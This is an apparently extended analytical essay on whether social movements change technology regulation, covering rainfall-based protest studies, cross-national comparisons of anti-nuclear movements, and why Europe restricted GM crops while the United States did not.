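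In *The Role of Social Movements in the Macro Political System*, Petrow argues that another reason scholars find little effect is that they study one movement and one policy at a time. He combined liberal protests on all subjects in the United States from 1972 to 1995 and found that they moved public opinion and Senate activity in a liberal direction, which in turn made the laws Congress passed more liberal. The effect was substantial only for the best-attended protests. This may well be right about American politics as a whole, but it does little to explain why Congress passed a particular safety law.

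Laws and budgets are both imperfect measures of risk regulation. Giugni preferred spending because counting laws gives a cosmetic measure the same weight as a fundamental reform. But a government can ban a pesticide or a reactor design without spending much, and such a ban would barely show up in his figures.

### What rain can show

Researchers can make a firmer causal claim if something unrelated to politics changes the amount of protest. On 15 April 2009, the Tea Party, a new conservative movement opposed to the Obama administration's spending, held rallies across the United States. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) uses data on rallies in 542 counties, with an average attendance of 815. Places with big rallies were probably more conservative to begin with, so comparing them with other places would not show what the rallies caused. But fewer people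 attend a rally in the rain, and whether it rains on a given day has nothing to do with local politics. The researchers therefore compared places that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with places that had the same chance of rain in April but stayed dry.

Where one more resident in every thousand protested, the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 midterm elections was 1.9 percentage points higher. Each extra protester therefore produced well over one extra Republican vote. Members of the House of Representatives also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts. As a check, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008 and found no cumulative effect as large.

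The method assumes that rain affected politics only by reducing the number of protesters. But rain may also make a rally gloomier or worsen its press coverage, in which case the estimate reflects the rally's quality as well as its size. That would still mean the rallies mattered. The effects were local and did not fade as politicians learned more about their voters. Madestam and colleagues take this as a sign that the rallies worked mainly because people met there and then organised, rather than because politicians learned what voters already thought.

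*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) used rainfall in a similar way to study violent black-led protests in 1968. It estimates that they shifted between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, which was probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency. Nonviolent protests had the opposite effect, and the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near them. That figure comes from comparing counties over time, not from rainfall, so it is harder to rule out that something else caused both the protests and the change in votes.

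Wasow attributes the difference largely to news coverage. Stories about nonviolent protests, especially those attacked by police or vigilantes, tended to focus on civil rights, while stories about violent protests focused on law and order. Organisers in the South often planned protests for the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening television news.

### Do radicals help moderates?

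Wasow's results suggest that militants can damage their own cause. Other scholars believe in a radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical fringe leads those in power to make concessions to the moderates. Johnson and colleagues found that protest and conventional lobbying together were associated with more environmental laws than either was separately, which is loosely consistent with this effect. But their figures cannot show whether officials were trying to contain the radicals.

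Experiments can test part of the causal claim, because the researcher decides who reads about radicals. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. When one group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants' support for a more moderate group in the same movement increased, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Radical demands did not have this effect.

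Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence about first impressions. They are much weaker evidence about policy, because a survey answer given just after reading a description is very different from a concession by an official. The experiments also don't contradict Wasow, since people may think better of a moderate organisation because of the radicals and still vote for a party that promises order.

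### From votes to technology rules

None of the rainfall studies or flank experiments measured a rule about a technology. The Tea Party's supporters could vote for a party that largely shared their views, while opponents of a technology often find that parties are split, as the Danish Social Democrats were over nuclear power. The rainfall studies compare larger and smaller rallies, so they cannot show what would have happened without a movement. They also need hundreds of gatherings on one day, while opponents of a reactor or a field trial usually gather at a few sites. Wasow's findings come from an unusual decade. The political scientist Ryan Enos told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that comparisons with the present are difficult because racial tension was near its peak then and the riots were far more destructive.

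The results probably carry over best to local decisions, such as drilling or waste-site permits, where elected officials answer to nearby residents, and least well to a national agency whose staff never face an election. A national ban is usually a single decision, with no large set of similar decisions to compare it with.

For a single decision, researchers have to reconstruct the steps between the protest and the rule. Kolb argues that scholars should do this in any case, because a correlation cannot explain how a movement's activities produced a change. Reconstructing the steps can also reveal influence that a count of protests would miss. In 1964 the Californian utility PG&E gave up a planned reactor at Bodega Bay after a six-year fight with local opponents. According to Piazza and Perretti, it then dropped its plan for a plant at Nipomo Dunes, fearing the same outcome. The Sierra Club,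 its main opponent there, agreed to support a plant at Diablo Canyon if the company left the dunes alone.

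## Why did protest stop nuclear power in some countries and not in others?

When a decision is too rare to study statistically within one country, researchers can compare countries, and nuclear power suits this unusually well. In the early 1970s, governments across Western Europe planned reactors at about the same time, and opponents of the reactors borrowed arguments from one another. Yet by 1988 France got most of its electricity from nuclear plants, while Denmark and Italy got none. Most scholars look for the reason in the political system that protesters faced, which they call the political opportunity structure. It includes features that make protest more or less likely to succeed, such as access to decision-makers, allies in parliament and the state's capacity to act.

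### Open and closed states, strong and weak ones

*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), by the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt, compares the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Later scholars argue with this comparison more than any other. Kitschelt thought the two things that mattered most about a state were how open it is to new demands and how well it can carry out its decisions.

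In *Political Process Approach*, Honda (1997) considers a state more open when many parties and groups can voice demands, when the legislature is independent of the government, and when interest groups compete for influence instead of bargaining through a few official partners. New demands must also have some way into a coalition that can make policy. Honda considers a state weak at carrying out its plans when its administration is decentralised, its government has little control over the economy, and its courts are independent.

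A political system's openness also affects what happens after a decision. Kitschelt argues in *Institucionalni pogoji za inovacije na področju energetske politike*, a Slovene translation of part of his 1983 book, that people whose demands the system shuts out will try to block the policy while officials are carrying it out. In a weak state, there are more points at which they can block it.

Kitschelt had one country for each combination, and predicted the tactics and results he expected there:

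| Country | Open to new demands? | Able to carry out plans? | Expected tactics | Expected change in policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Working through institutions | Much |
| United States | Open | Weak | Working through institutions | Little, tending to stalemate |
| France | Closed | Strong | Confrontation | Little |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Mostly confrontation | Little, tending to stalemate |

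He also expected movements in the closed states to turn against the political system itself, for example by founding green parties.

Opponents of reactors mainly want to prevent something, so a stalemate is nearly as good as a victory for them. Kriesi argues in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements* that challengers can often veto a policy in a weak state, but that such a state seldom manages to carry out the reforms they ask for.

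The reactor figures support this part of the theory. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, a 2006 draft, estimates how much of each country's planned nuclear programme had failed to materialise by the time of Chernobyl: 40% in the United States, 34% in West Germany, 7.6% in Sweden and none in France. The two weak states therefore lost at least a third of their planned programmes, while the two strong states built nearly everything. Openness seems to have made little difference to the number of reactors. But Sweden held a national referendum on nuclear power in 1980, so protesters there may have made gains that the reactor figures don't measure.

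Kitschelt's classification of countries is less certain than it appears in his table. Kolb scored countries from 0 to 2 on six institutional features, including federalism, referendums and the strength of judicial review, and added up the scores. West Germany, which Kitschelt called closed, scored 8, the same as the United States. Sweden, which he called open, scored 2, one point more than France. They disagree partly because Kolb counted federalism and strong courts as points of access, while Kitschelt treated them as sources of weakness. But Kitschelt's theory is hard to test with four cases when two careful scholars classify them so differently.

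In *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, Rucht compared the struggles over nuclear power in the United States, France and West Germany, and found the idea of political opportunity structure "too simplistic" to explain the variety of groups, strategies and forms of protest. Honda reports a related criticism, that fixed institutions cannot explain why a movement grows, shrinks or changes its tactics over time.

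Kitschelt classed lawsuits as a way of working through institutions, so his framework implies that a closed state like France should have few of them. In *Critiquing Kitschelt*, Hilson argues that Kitschelt got the amount of French litigation wrong and that his framework fails as a result.

Legal institutions probably help explain why antinuclear lawsuits achieved more in West Germany than in France. According to Kolb, French opponents sued over more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981, and filed about as many cases per reactor as the Germans did. French courts dismissed most of the cases. France had no atomic energy law, only regulations and decrees, so opponents could challenge little except procedural errors. After a 1976 amendment, German law required every precaution that science and technology allowed. That vague standard left judges to decide what was safe enough, and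 in 1977 they ordered work to stop at four sites. At one of them, Brokdorf, the court asked how it could identify the public interest when politicians disagreed about it. These victories were temporary, and Kitschelt noted in 1986 that no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had ever permanently revoked a reactor's licence.

Kriesi's own solution was to consider both a country's institutions and whether its authorities traditionally exclude challengers or accommodate them. He described the Netherlands as a strong, centralised state with a long practice of compromise among its religious and political blocs, so he expected Dutch protesters to win concessions even though they had no formal power to block anything. This prediction fits the Dutch record much better than Kitschelt's scheme would.

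### Plans and results in eight countries

Koopmans and Duyvendak compared the nuclear power that eight countries planned in 1974 with what they had in 1988, and then compared the results with public opinion. In the table, opponents' lead is the percentage who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile, so a minus sign means supporters led. The Swiss figures are the margins in referendums held in 1979 and 1990.

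| Country | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Share in 1988 | Portion of plan realised | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 50% | 66% | 132% | 12 | 6 |
| France | 68% | 70% | 103% | 2 | −3 |
| Switzerland | 44% | 37% | 84% | −2 | 10 |
| West Germany | 47% | 34% | 72% | 11 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 19% | 44% | −32 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | 11% | 26 | 27 |
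| Italy | 43% | 0% | 0% | −24 | 46 |
| Denmark | 23% | 0% | 0% | −3 | 49 |

They used these figures to reject several explanations. Living near reactors does not explain opposition, which by 1987 was weak in France and Belgium, the countries with the most nuclear power. Nor does dependence on foreign fuel explain why France and Denmark differed, because the Danes imported even more of their energy than the French. Governments also did not simply follow public opinion. In 1978 the French and Belgian publics were more hostile to nuclear power than the Danes or Italians, yet the French and Belgian governments went on to build the most.

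Koopmans and Duyvendak concluded that public opinion on nuclear power had mostly followed from whether protest succeeded. People tend to stop thinking of something as a problem when they see no way of stopping it, and when a government gives up its reactors, the public takes this as proof that something was wrong with the reactors.

The argument that public opinion followed nuclear policy is most convincing for France and Belgium, where opposition declined as the reactors were built, while opposition held steady or grew everywhere else. The argument fits Italy much less well, because the Chernobyl accident happened between the two surveys. By Kolb's count, Italy had lost only a quarter of its nuclear programme before the accident. Italians probably turned against nuclear power because of the accident, and the closures came afterwards.

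Kolb also found cases in which the public opposed nuclear power before the government gave way. In August 1976 the Danish prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from polls how strong the opposition was and declared that Denmark could introduce nuclear power only with broad public support. In the Netherlands, opponents far outnumbered supporters in 1978, three years before a new coalition dropped the plan for three more reactors. In Spain, opponents led by almost 20 points before the Socialists won the October 1982 election and suspended work on five plants.

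Kolb's Irish evidence is weaker. Most Irish people with an opinion favoured nuclear power in 1978 and opposed it by 1982, and the government shelved its only planned plant between the two surveys, in May 1980. Kolb assumed that opinion had changed at a steady rate and so put opponents about 10 points ahead by then, but the surveys are also consistent with opinion changing after the decision. Overall, it seems likely that hostile opinion helped to stop reactors in several countries, and that stopping them then made opinion more hostile.

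The planned shares are also less reliable than they look, because governments kept revising their plans. After the 1973 oil crisis, France and several other countries planned far more reactors than the 1974 forecasts allowed for. Belgium ended up with 324% more nuclear capacity than forecast in 1974, but only 4% more than forecast in 1982. West Germany built the capacity forecast in 1974, but about a third less than forecast in 1977. Later forecasts have the opposite problem, because planners had by then allowed for the protests. Kolb therefore counted individual reactors.

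Kolb's count matters most for Britain. He found no British reactors lost before Chernobyl, and Britain built roughly the capacity that the 1974 forecast implied. Koopmans and Duyvendak put Britain's shortfall in nuclear electricity down to the industry's own troubles, because the anti-nuclear movement there was so weak. The shortfall could have arisen even though the reactors were built, if they started late or ran badly. On Kolb's measure, Britain had a weak movement and no effect on the number of reactors, as most theories would predict.

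### The same accident in four countries

Differences between national plans complicate these comparisons. Chernobyl allows a cleaner one, because every country in Western Europe learned of the accident in the same few days. People could not see or feel the radiation, so they depended on officials and the news to tell them how worried to be. The average dose over the following year was higher in West Germany and Switzerland than in France or the Netherlands. But in the first weeks nobody could tell which areas would be worst affected, and some parts of France recorded radiation up to 400 times the normal level.

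Koopmans and Duyvendak found that protest surged only in West Germany, where people blockaded sites, sabotaged electricity pylons and held mass demonstrations. Switzerland had a few mass demonstrations, attendance at protests in France did not rise significantly, and the few rallies in the Netherlands drew a few dozen people each. Germans demonstrated in Saarbrücken against a French plant at Cattenom, just over the border, but the French did not protest against it.

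They explain the German surge partly by timing, since the campaign against the Wackersdorf reprocessing plant was at its height. Political parties were also divided. The Social Democrats had opposed Wackersdorf since 1984, and after the Chernobyl accident they resolved to phase out nuclear power within ten years. Several state branches of the liberal Free Democrats, who were in the national government, came out against the plant, and some prominent Christian Democrats expressed doubts about nuclear energy. The federal and Bavarian governments were still determined to build the plant. Protesters therefore had a reason to go on and some hope of winning.

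Federalism also helped the German protest movement. French authorities said the radioactive cloud from Chernobyl had stopped at the border, and hardly any officials contradicted them. The German federal government also said there was no acute danger, but it could not stop state and local governments from banning fresh vegetables and closing playgrounds.

In Switzerland, protesters had a target in the disputed plant at Kaiseraugst, where construction was about to start, until the government postponed the project in October 1986. The Dutch government had deprived protesters of a target even sooner by postponing its decision on new reactors before the election. In France, the movement had been marginal since the Socialists took office, and every major party still supported nuclear power.

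Evidence from four countries and one accident cannot show which of these explanations matters most, but it does show that the size of a protest is a poor guide to its effect. The Dutch and Swiss governments postponed reactors after little or moderate protest, while the German federal government kept to its policy despite the largest protests. A quick concession removes the reason to demonstrate, so a researcher who only counted demonstrations would find the least pressure where the government had moved fastest.

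Koopmans and Duyvendak found a similar pattern over the longer period from 1975 to 1989. Turnout at anti-nuclear protests was about 26,000 per million inhabitants in West Germany and 24,000 in Switzerland, where the movements had some success, but 15,000 in the Netherlands and 9,000 in France. They reason that failure discourages protesters, while a big victory leaves them with only the hardest goals. After blocking new reactors, the Dutch movement had to campaign to close two working ones, and it found little political support for this.

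### Three Mile Island and the price of reactors

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 also led to more protest, above all nearby. Koopmans and Duyvendak cite a study by the sociologist Edward Walsh, who documented a strong increase in anti-nuclear activity around Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Walsh also thought that the level of organisation before the accident had mattered. A national movement already existed, and Adair (2001), in *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power*, credits the Clamshell Alliance with starting it through the campaign at Seabrook, three years before the accident. The accident had effects in Europe too. In Spain, the Socialists and Communists took firmly anti-nuclear positions only after Three Mile Island.

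American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, and they never completed any of the few they ordered between then and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The stricter rules that followed the accident cannot, then, have ended the building boom. After the oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than forecasters had expected, so companies were building plants they did not need, at rising cost. Some scholars therefore doubt that protest had much to do with the cutbacks. Nichols, for example, argued in 1987 that utilities abandoned reactors, even half-built ones, mainly for economic reasons.

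Kolb accepts this but argues that the economics were partly a product of politics. Lawsuits and protests delayed construction, and licensing officials became slower and more careful so that courts would not overturn their decisions. Stricter safety requirements doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of capacity, and tripled the engineering design work. A 1981 German estimate put the cost of nuclear electricity at 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.1 without court orders and changing safety requirements. The delays also gave utilities time to see that demand was falling short and to cancel projects.

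In West Germany, the connection between protest and delay is fairly clear. After the clashes at Brokdorf in 1976, the governing parties split over nuclear power, and the government began to require proof that operators could dispose of their waste. Officials issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982.

The cost estimates are weaker evidence. The figure of 14.7 pfennigs appeared in a nuclear industry magazine, whose readers had reason to blame the courts. Engineers and regulators were also learning about new hazards during the 1970s and would have tightened some standards without any protest. Kolb's figure of 40% for the United States includes every reactor that utilities planned but never built, whatever the reason, so it is better read as an upper limit on what protest achieved.

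Slower demand cannot be the whole explanation either, because it affected France as well. The French government trimmed its programme slightly to avoid excess capacity. It could keep the cuts small because one state-owned company built all the plants with government backing, whereas American utilities were separate businesses that had to justify each plant to investors and state regulators. Kitschelt considered a related explanation, that governments protect nuclear power when their country has no strong oil companies. He rejected it because West Germany and Sweden also had weak energy industries and still retreated from nuclear power.

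The most likely explanation for the American case is that slow growth in electricity demand made many reactors unnecessary and opponents made waiting for them more expensive. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Sociology Lens' *Movements against nuclear power* notes that accidents like this one periodically revive the anti-nuclear movement, unlike most other movements. The direct danger to Germany, Britain and France was negligible and much the same in all three, so it cannot explain their different responses.

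Germany responded most strongly to the Fukushima accident of March 2011. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a phase-out law in 2002, but in late 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the lives of the reactors. Within days of the accident she suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. Later that month the Greens did well enough in the state election in Baden-Württemberg, long a conservative stronghold, to lead its next government. By the summer parliament had voted, with support from nearly every party, to close all the remaining reactors by the end of 2022.

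The British government asked its chief nuclear inspector to review safety. He found no reason to restrict the operation of British plants, and in July parliament approved a list of eight sites for new ones. In France, President Nicolas Sarkozy ordered safety checks and ruled out a phase-out. Before the 2012 elections, the Socialists made an agreement with the Greens, and the Socialist candidate, François Hollande, promised to cut nuclear power's share of electricity from about three-quarters to half by 2025.

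The German government gave way to protesters in 2011 but not in 1986, when protests there were much larger than anywhere else in Western Europe. Germany's institutions had hardly changed in between, so they alone cannot explain the difference, but its party system had changed a good deal. In 1986 the Greens had been in the national parliament for only three years. By 2011 they had governed the country and could take votes that other parties needed. Merkel could also mostly return to a phase-out that her predecessors had negotiated. In France, too, the one notable concession came from a party that needed Green votes. Britain's electoral system gives small parties few seats, and its two largest parties both supported new reactors.

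### When politicians disagree

*The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, which compares countries in Western Europe and beyond, argues that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protest is enough to turn policy against nuclear power. France had both in the late 1970s and still built its reactors.

Kolb compared eighteen countries up to 1986 to find out what else it takes for protest to stop nuclear power. He used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to relate various conditions to the share of reactors lost. Conflict among political parties over nuclear power had the strongest correlation, at 0.63. Movements also did better where they only had to keep nuclear power out (0.60), where the population was small (0.58) and where public opinion was hostile to nuclear power (0.57). The correlation for the strength of the movement was 0.34, which was not statistically significant, and for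 the openness of institutions it was only 0.11.

The result for institutions changed when Kolb left out Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had no nuclear plants when their movements began. Among the other fourteen countries, population made no significant difference, while the correlation with openness rose to 0.51. Kolb's explanation is that a government with no reactors has invested little and can avoid a fight by dropping the idea, whereas one that already has reactors is committed to them, so opponents have to obstruct its plans one at a time through courts, state governments or referendums.

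That distinction is useful, and earlier comparisons had missed it. The finding about parties needs more caution. Kolb gave his highest score for conflict to countries where a major party actively opposed building reactors, so it is unsurprising that those countries built fewer. Protest may also create party conflict. Kolb thinks so, and concludes that his results support the indirect-effect model better than the joint-effect model that Giugni favoured. However, he had no data over time to show protest changing politicians' positions.

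Protest stopped nuclear power in Austria only narrowly. The government had finished a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf by 1978, and the ruling Social Democrats called a referendum on whether to switch it on, expecting to win. The conservative People's Party officially took no side, but its chairman and most of its other leaders argued for a "No". Voters rejected the plant by 50.47% to 49.53%, and it never opened. Kolb thinks the anti-nuclear movement would very probably have lost without those conservative leaders, but in his figures he still counts Austria, like Denmark, as a country where nuclear power failed completely.

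## Why did Europe restrict genetically modified crops when the United States did not?

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops had no accident like Three Mile Island or Chernobyl to point to, as opponents of nuclear power did. Yet by 2000 the European Union had stopped approving new GM varieties and its shops sold hardly any GM food. *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that American farmers were by then using GM seed for more than half of the country's soybeans and over 70% of its cotton. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic were judging much the same plants, so the plants cannot explain the difference.

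### What the first rules covered

European and American rules started out alike. In 1974 a group of leading scientists called for a pause in genetic engineering research, and two years later the US National Institutes of Health set safety rules for federally funded experiments. The rules diverged in the 1980s over whether regulators should assess the finished product or the process used to make it.

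Lynch and Vogel, in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, describe how the American government decided mostly in private how to regulate GM organisms. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted new ways to assess their risks, but a White House working group set up in 1984, whose meetings were closed to the public, decided that existing laws were enough. Three federal agencies divided the work and judged each product rather than how it was made. In May 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that the Flavr Savr, a tomato with a longer shelf life, was as safe as any other tomato, and did not require a label.

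The European Commission's environment directorate led the drafting of Directive 90/220, which the EU adopted in 1990. The directive made genetic modification itself the trigger for regulation. A company had to submit a risk assessment before a field trial and apply again before selling the crop, at which point any member state could object. Even after approval, a government could suspend a product if it had good reason to think it dangerous. Hesitant governments therefore had several chances to oppose a crop, years before most voters had heard of GM crops. A British company that applied to sell a GM oilseed rape in 1994 did not get approval until mid-1997, and only after agreeing to label the product. Ely, Friedrich and colleagues (2022) argue in *Governing Agricultural Biotechnologies in the United States, the United Kingdom, and Germany* that the directive also gave campaigners an opening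 by treating GM organisms as unfamiliar and risky.

### From mad cows to a halt on approvals

In March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and had probably caught it through exposure to BSE, or "mad cow disease". The government had denied for years that BSE endangered humans, and the European Commission had accepted its assurances.

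Later that year the first American GM soybeans reached Europe. They were only about 2% of the US harvest, but exporters had mixed them with the rest and not labelled them. European retailers demanded that the Americans separate the two kinds, and the German division of Unilever cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes unless the seller could guarantee that it contained no GM beans. In December the Commission approved a GM maize from a Swiss company despite objections from several governments.

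The EU first responded by requiring labels on some new foods in May 1997. It extended the requirement to GM soya and maize that September, and in January 2000 set the threshold at 1% GM content. Meanwhile, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth were trying to influence the approval procedure. Mohorčich (2018), in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us ...?*, describes how they supplied scientific papers and contacts to regulators in Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg. These regulators were already cautious, and they objected to applications or asked for more data. By 1998 they had asked for so much data that approvals stopped.

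In June 1999 the EU's environment ministers declared their support for a moratorium, which lasted until 2004, after the EU had introduced new rules on labelling GM ingredients and tracing them through the supply chain. The United States and its allies took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in May 2003, and three years later a panel ruled the moratorium unlawful (Jasanoff 2008, *Trading Uncertainties*). The ruling had little effect on what European farmers grew. More than a decade later, Mohorčich found that only one GM crop could legally be grown in the EU, an insect-resistant maize grown by Spanish farmers.

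American policy changed very little over the same years. The area under GM crops rose fifteenfold between 1996 and 1998. In August 1999 only a third of Americans knew that supermarkets sold GM food. In May 1999 researchers at Cornell University reported that pest-resistant maize could kill the larvae of monarch butterflies. Congress held hearings, and a member introduced a labelling bill that autumn, but neither led to compulsory labels at the time. In 2000 taco shells turned out to contain StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed. The resulting debate about segregating crops soon faded.

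### From the campaign to the seed firm

European campaigners against genetically modified crops did not have to wait for a law, and Schurman (2004) argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that the structure of the food industry was a main reason for their success. She extends the idea of political opportunity to companies with the term "industry opportunity structure", meaning the features of an industry, such as exposed brands and concentrated buyers, that make it more or less vulnerable to campaigners.

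Pressure against GM crops passed up the supply chain from supermarkets to seed companies. In 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Sainsbury's and then nearly every large supermarket chain in Europe followed. The supermarkets told food processors that they would no longer accept GM ingredients, and the processors looked for non-GM soya and maize. Farmers, including many outside the EU, stopped planting varieties that they might not be able to sell. With fewer buyers, the seed companies cut back their work on new GM crops.

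Each firm gave way because it risked losing customers to its rivals. Two decades of mergers had left European food retailing in the hands of a few large chains, which could dictate to their suppliers but competed fiercely over the quality of their own-brand food. Dropping GM soya cost them little, because other suppliers were available and shoppers gained almost nothing from GM crops. *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (Bernauer, 2003) cites an estimate that if every farmer in the world adopted GM maize and soya, maize prices would fall by 4.9% and soya prices by 1.7%.

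The EU then required food with genetically modified ingredients to be labelled, which formally gave consumers a choice. But supermarkets could avoid printing "genetically modified" on a packet by changing the recipe, and most did, so the rule removed these products from shelves almost as thoroughly as a ban would have.

In *Targeting capital*, Schurman and Munro (2009) compared the British and American campaigns against GM food and concluded that the British one effectively closed the market there, while the American one had negligible impact. In the United States, grain handlers and processors were the concentrated part of the food industry, and retailers were more dispersed.

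The exceptions within the United States are probably the best evidence for this account, because they allow a comparison within one country. The GM potato disappeared after restaurant chains told farmers they were worried about campaigns over french fries, although no regulator had objected to the potato. In May 2004 Monsanto, the largest American seller of GM seed, gave up its GM wheat because farmers feared losing buyers in Europe and Japan (Financial Times' *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004)). GM soya and maize survived, and Americans eat them mostly as oil, starch and syrup in processed food, where hardly anyone notices them.

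Industry structure explains the timing less well. In the summer of 1996, the company Zeneca was selling tomato paste in Britain in tins proudly labelled as genetically altered, and it outsold every competitor. British supermarkets were almost as concentrated then as when they turned against GM food two years later, but by that time they expected their customers to react differently.

### How protest split German drug companies

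Protest affected investment by German drug companies even though they sold mostly through doctors rather than supermarkets and patients showed no objection to genetically engineered medicines from abroad. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) found this in a study of six of the largest companies, covering 1980 to 1990. The study used newspaper articles, television debates, company documents and 18 interviews with participants, including executives, scientists and activists.

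The protest worked by weakening the people inside each company who wanted to invest in biotechnology, even though activists had no seats on the boards and the executives rejected their arguments. Scientists found their work under moral attack, partly because campaigners linked genetics to Nazi eugenics, and some did not tell their children what they worked on. Executives from the chemicals side of a company, who were competing for the same money, could cite public hostility as a reason to spend it elsewhere.

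Protest also made the investments look riskier. Approval for a new plant took a few months in conservative Bavaria but four years or more in Frankfurt, where residents filed objections on forms that activists had prepared. Hesse, which includes Frankfurt, had a Green environment minister from 1985. His ministry revoked and blocked permits for the chemical and drug company Hoechst until a new government restored them. By one executive's rule of thumb, launching a drug a year late cut its total return by 30%, while overspending the development budget by half cut it by only 10%.

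In 1988 Hoechst's board decided to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany. Bayer set up production in California and BASF planned its main research centre near Boston. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim, which specialised in medicines and were based in places with little activism, carried on and launched several products in the 1990s.

With only six companies, the effects of internal make-up and location are hard to separate, since Hoechst and Bayer were both diversified and close to centres of protest. The case of Schering, in Berlin, makes this slightly easier. It held back from biotechnology in the late 1980s, but after new managers refocused it on medicines, it bought two American biotechnology companies in 1990, even though local opposition continued. This suggests that a company's internal make-up mattered as well as its location.

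The German parliament passed a law in 1990 that permitted most of what the activists opposed. Judged by legislation, the movement failed, but it had helped to drive several companies' investment abroad. The activists then turned from medicines to food.

### How strict countries pulled the others along

The EU's rules also became stricter, which the decisions of retailers and company executives do not explain. *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, by Bernauer and Meins (2003), explains the change through both interest groups and institutions. Political economists usually expect producers to beat consumer groups, because a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of shoppers with little at stake. In Europe, public outrage helped campaigners to organise, and their campaigns divided the biotechnology companies from the retailers, processors and farmers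 who might have defended them. The American coalition of seed companies, farmers and food processors stayed together.

The institutional part of the argument concerns the EU's single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely. If Austria bans a GM maize that Spain allows, trade between them is at risk, and governments can protect it either by making Austria relax its rules or by making everyone else's stricter. Public opinion in about half the member states ruled out relaxing the rules, so the more permissive governments repeatedly accepted stricter ones to preserve the market. Bernauer calls this "ratcheting up". American states had much less freedom to set their own rules because three federal bodies made the decisions.

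The ratchet is most plausible for countries such as Spain, Finland and the Netherlands, where no more than 31% of people opposed GM food even in 1999, so governments had little domestic reason to want strict rules. It explains less about France and Britain, which changed their positions largely because of protest at home. The French government had been among the strongest supporters of GM crops. The Greens joined it in 1997, their environment minister refused consent for two products that had already been approved, and by 1999 France was pushing to suspend all new approvals.

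A more cynical explanation is that Europe was protecting its farmers from American competition. Lynch and Vogel tested this and found little evidence for it. The EU grew only 6–12% of the soybeans it used, so keeping out American soya protected few farmers and made animal feed more expensive for many. European seed companies, such as Novartis, lost sales too. But European governments probably did have less to lose from restricting the crops. Just Food reported estimates that biotechnology companies employed about 39,000 people in the EU and 153,000 in the United States.

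### Food, farming and experts

Bernauer and Meins take public outrage as their starting point, but the outrage itself needs explaining. Stephan (2012), in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs*, looks for its source in European moral values and in what food and farming mean to people. In many European focus groups, participants did not use the word "risk" and talked more about danger and what was morally acceptable. Opposition also came before the food scandals. In a 1995 survey that Lynch and Vogel cite, 85% of Swedes, 60% of Austrians and 39% of British people considered genetic engineering a serious health hazard, compared with 21% of Americans.

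That is the best evidence for the cultural account, and its critics don't really answer it, though they do show that several popular versions of the account are wrong. Lynch and Vogel point out that European farmers use pesticides heavily and that Europeans eat plenty of processed food, particularly in Britain, where hostility to GM food was among the strongest. *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) traces the movement to the United States, about thirty years earlier. Europeans are not always more cautious either, since American regulators were stricter in the 1970s and 1980s (AICGS, 2013).

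Culture explains countries' initial levels of opposition to GM food better than it explains how much that opposition grew. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose by one percentage point in Sweden and Austria, where it was already high, but from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Attachments to food and landscape do not change enough in three years to explain increases as large as those in France and Greece.

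Jasanoff also looks at national habits, but focuses on how people judge expertise. She argues that Americans trust experts for their professional credentials, and leading molecular biologists assured the government that genetic engineering was precise and predictable. The British rely more on the personal standing of trusted individuals, while German committees win acceptance by including people with different political views. On this view, BSE did particular damage in Britain because the authorities had relied so heavily on people whose assurances turned out to be wrong.

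This fits the British case well, but the same habits produced the opposite result in embryo research. British policy there stayed among the most permissive in Europe, helped by the reputation of Mary Warnock, the philosopher who chaired the committee behind the 1990 law. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell 2000) found that people across Europe also kept supporting medical uses of biotechnology while turning against GM food. The distrust seems to have been mainly about food and the people responsible for its safety.

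### Distrust from a different product

Vogel's explanation is strongest here. He and Lynch argue that Europe was moving towards stricter regulation in general, as the United States had a generation earlier. In 1989, for instance, an environmental group's campaign forced American regulators to ban Alar, a chemical that apple growers used, although the scientific evidence was thin. Lynch and Vogel attribute Europe's change to wider public support for strict standards, the EU's growing role as a regulator, and a series of regulatory failures, of which BSE was the worst.

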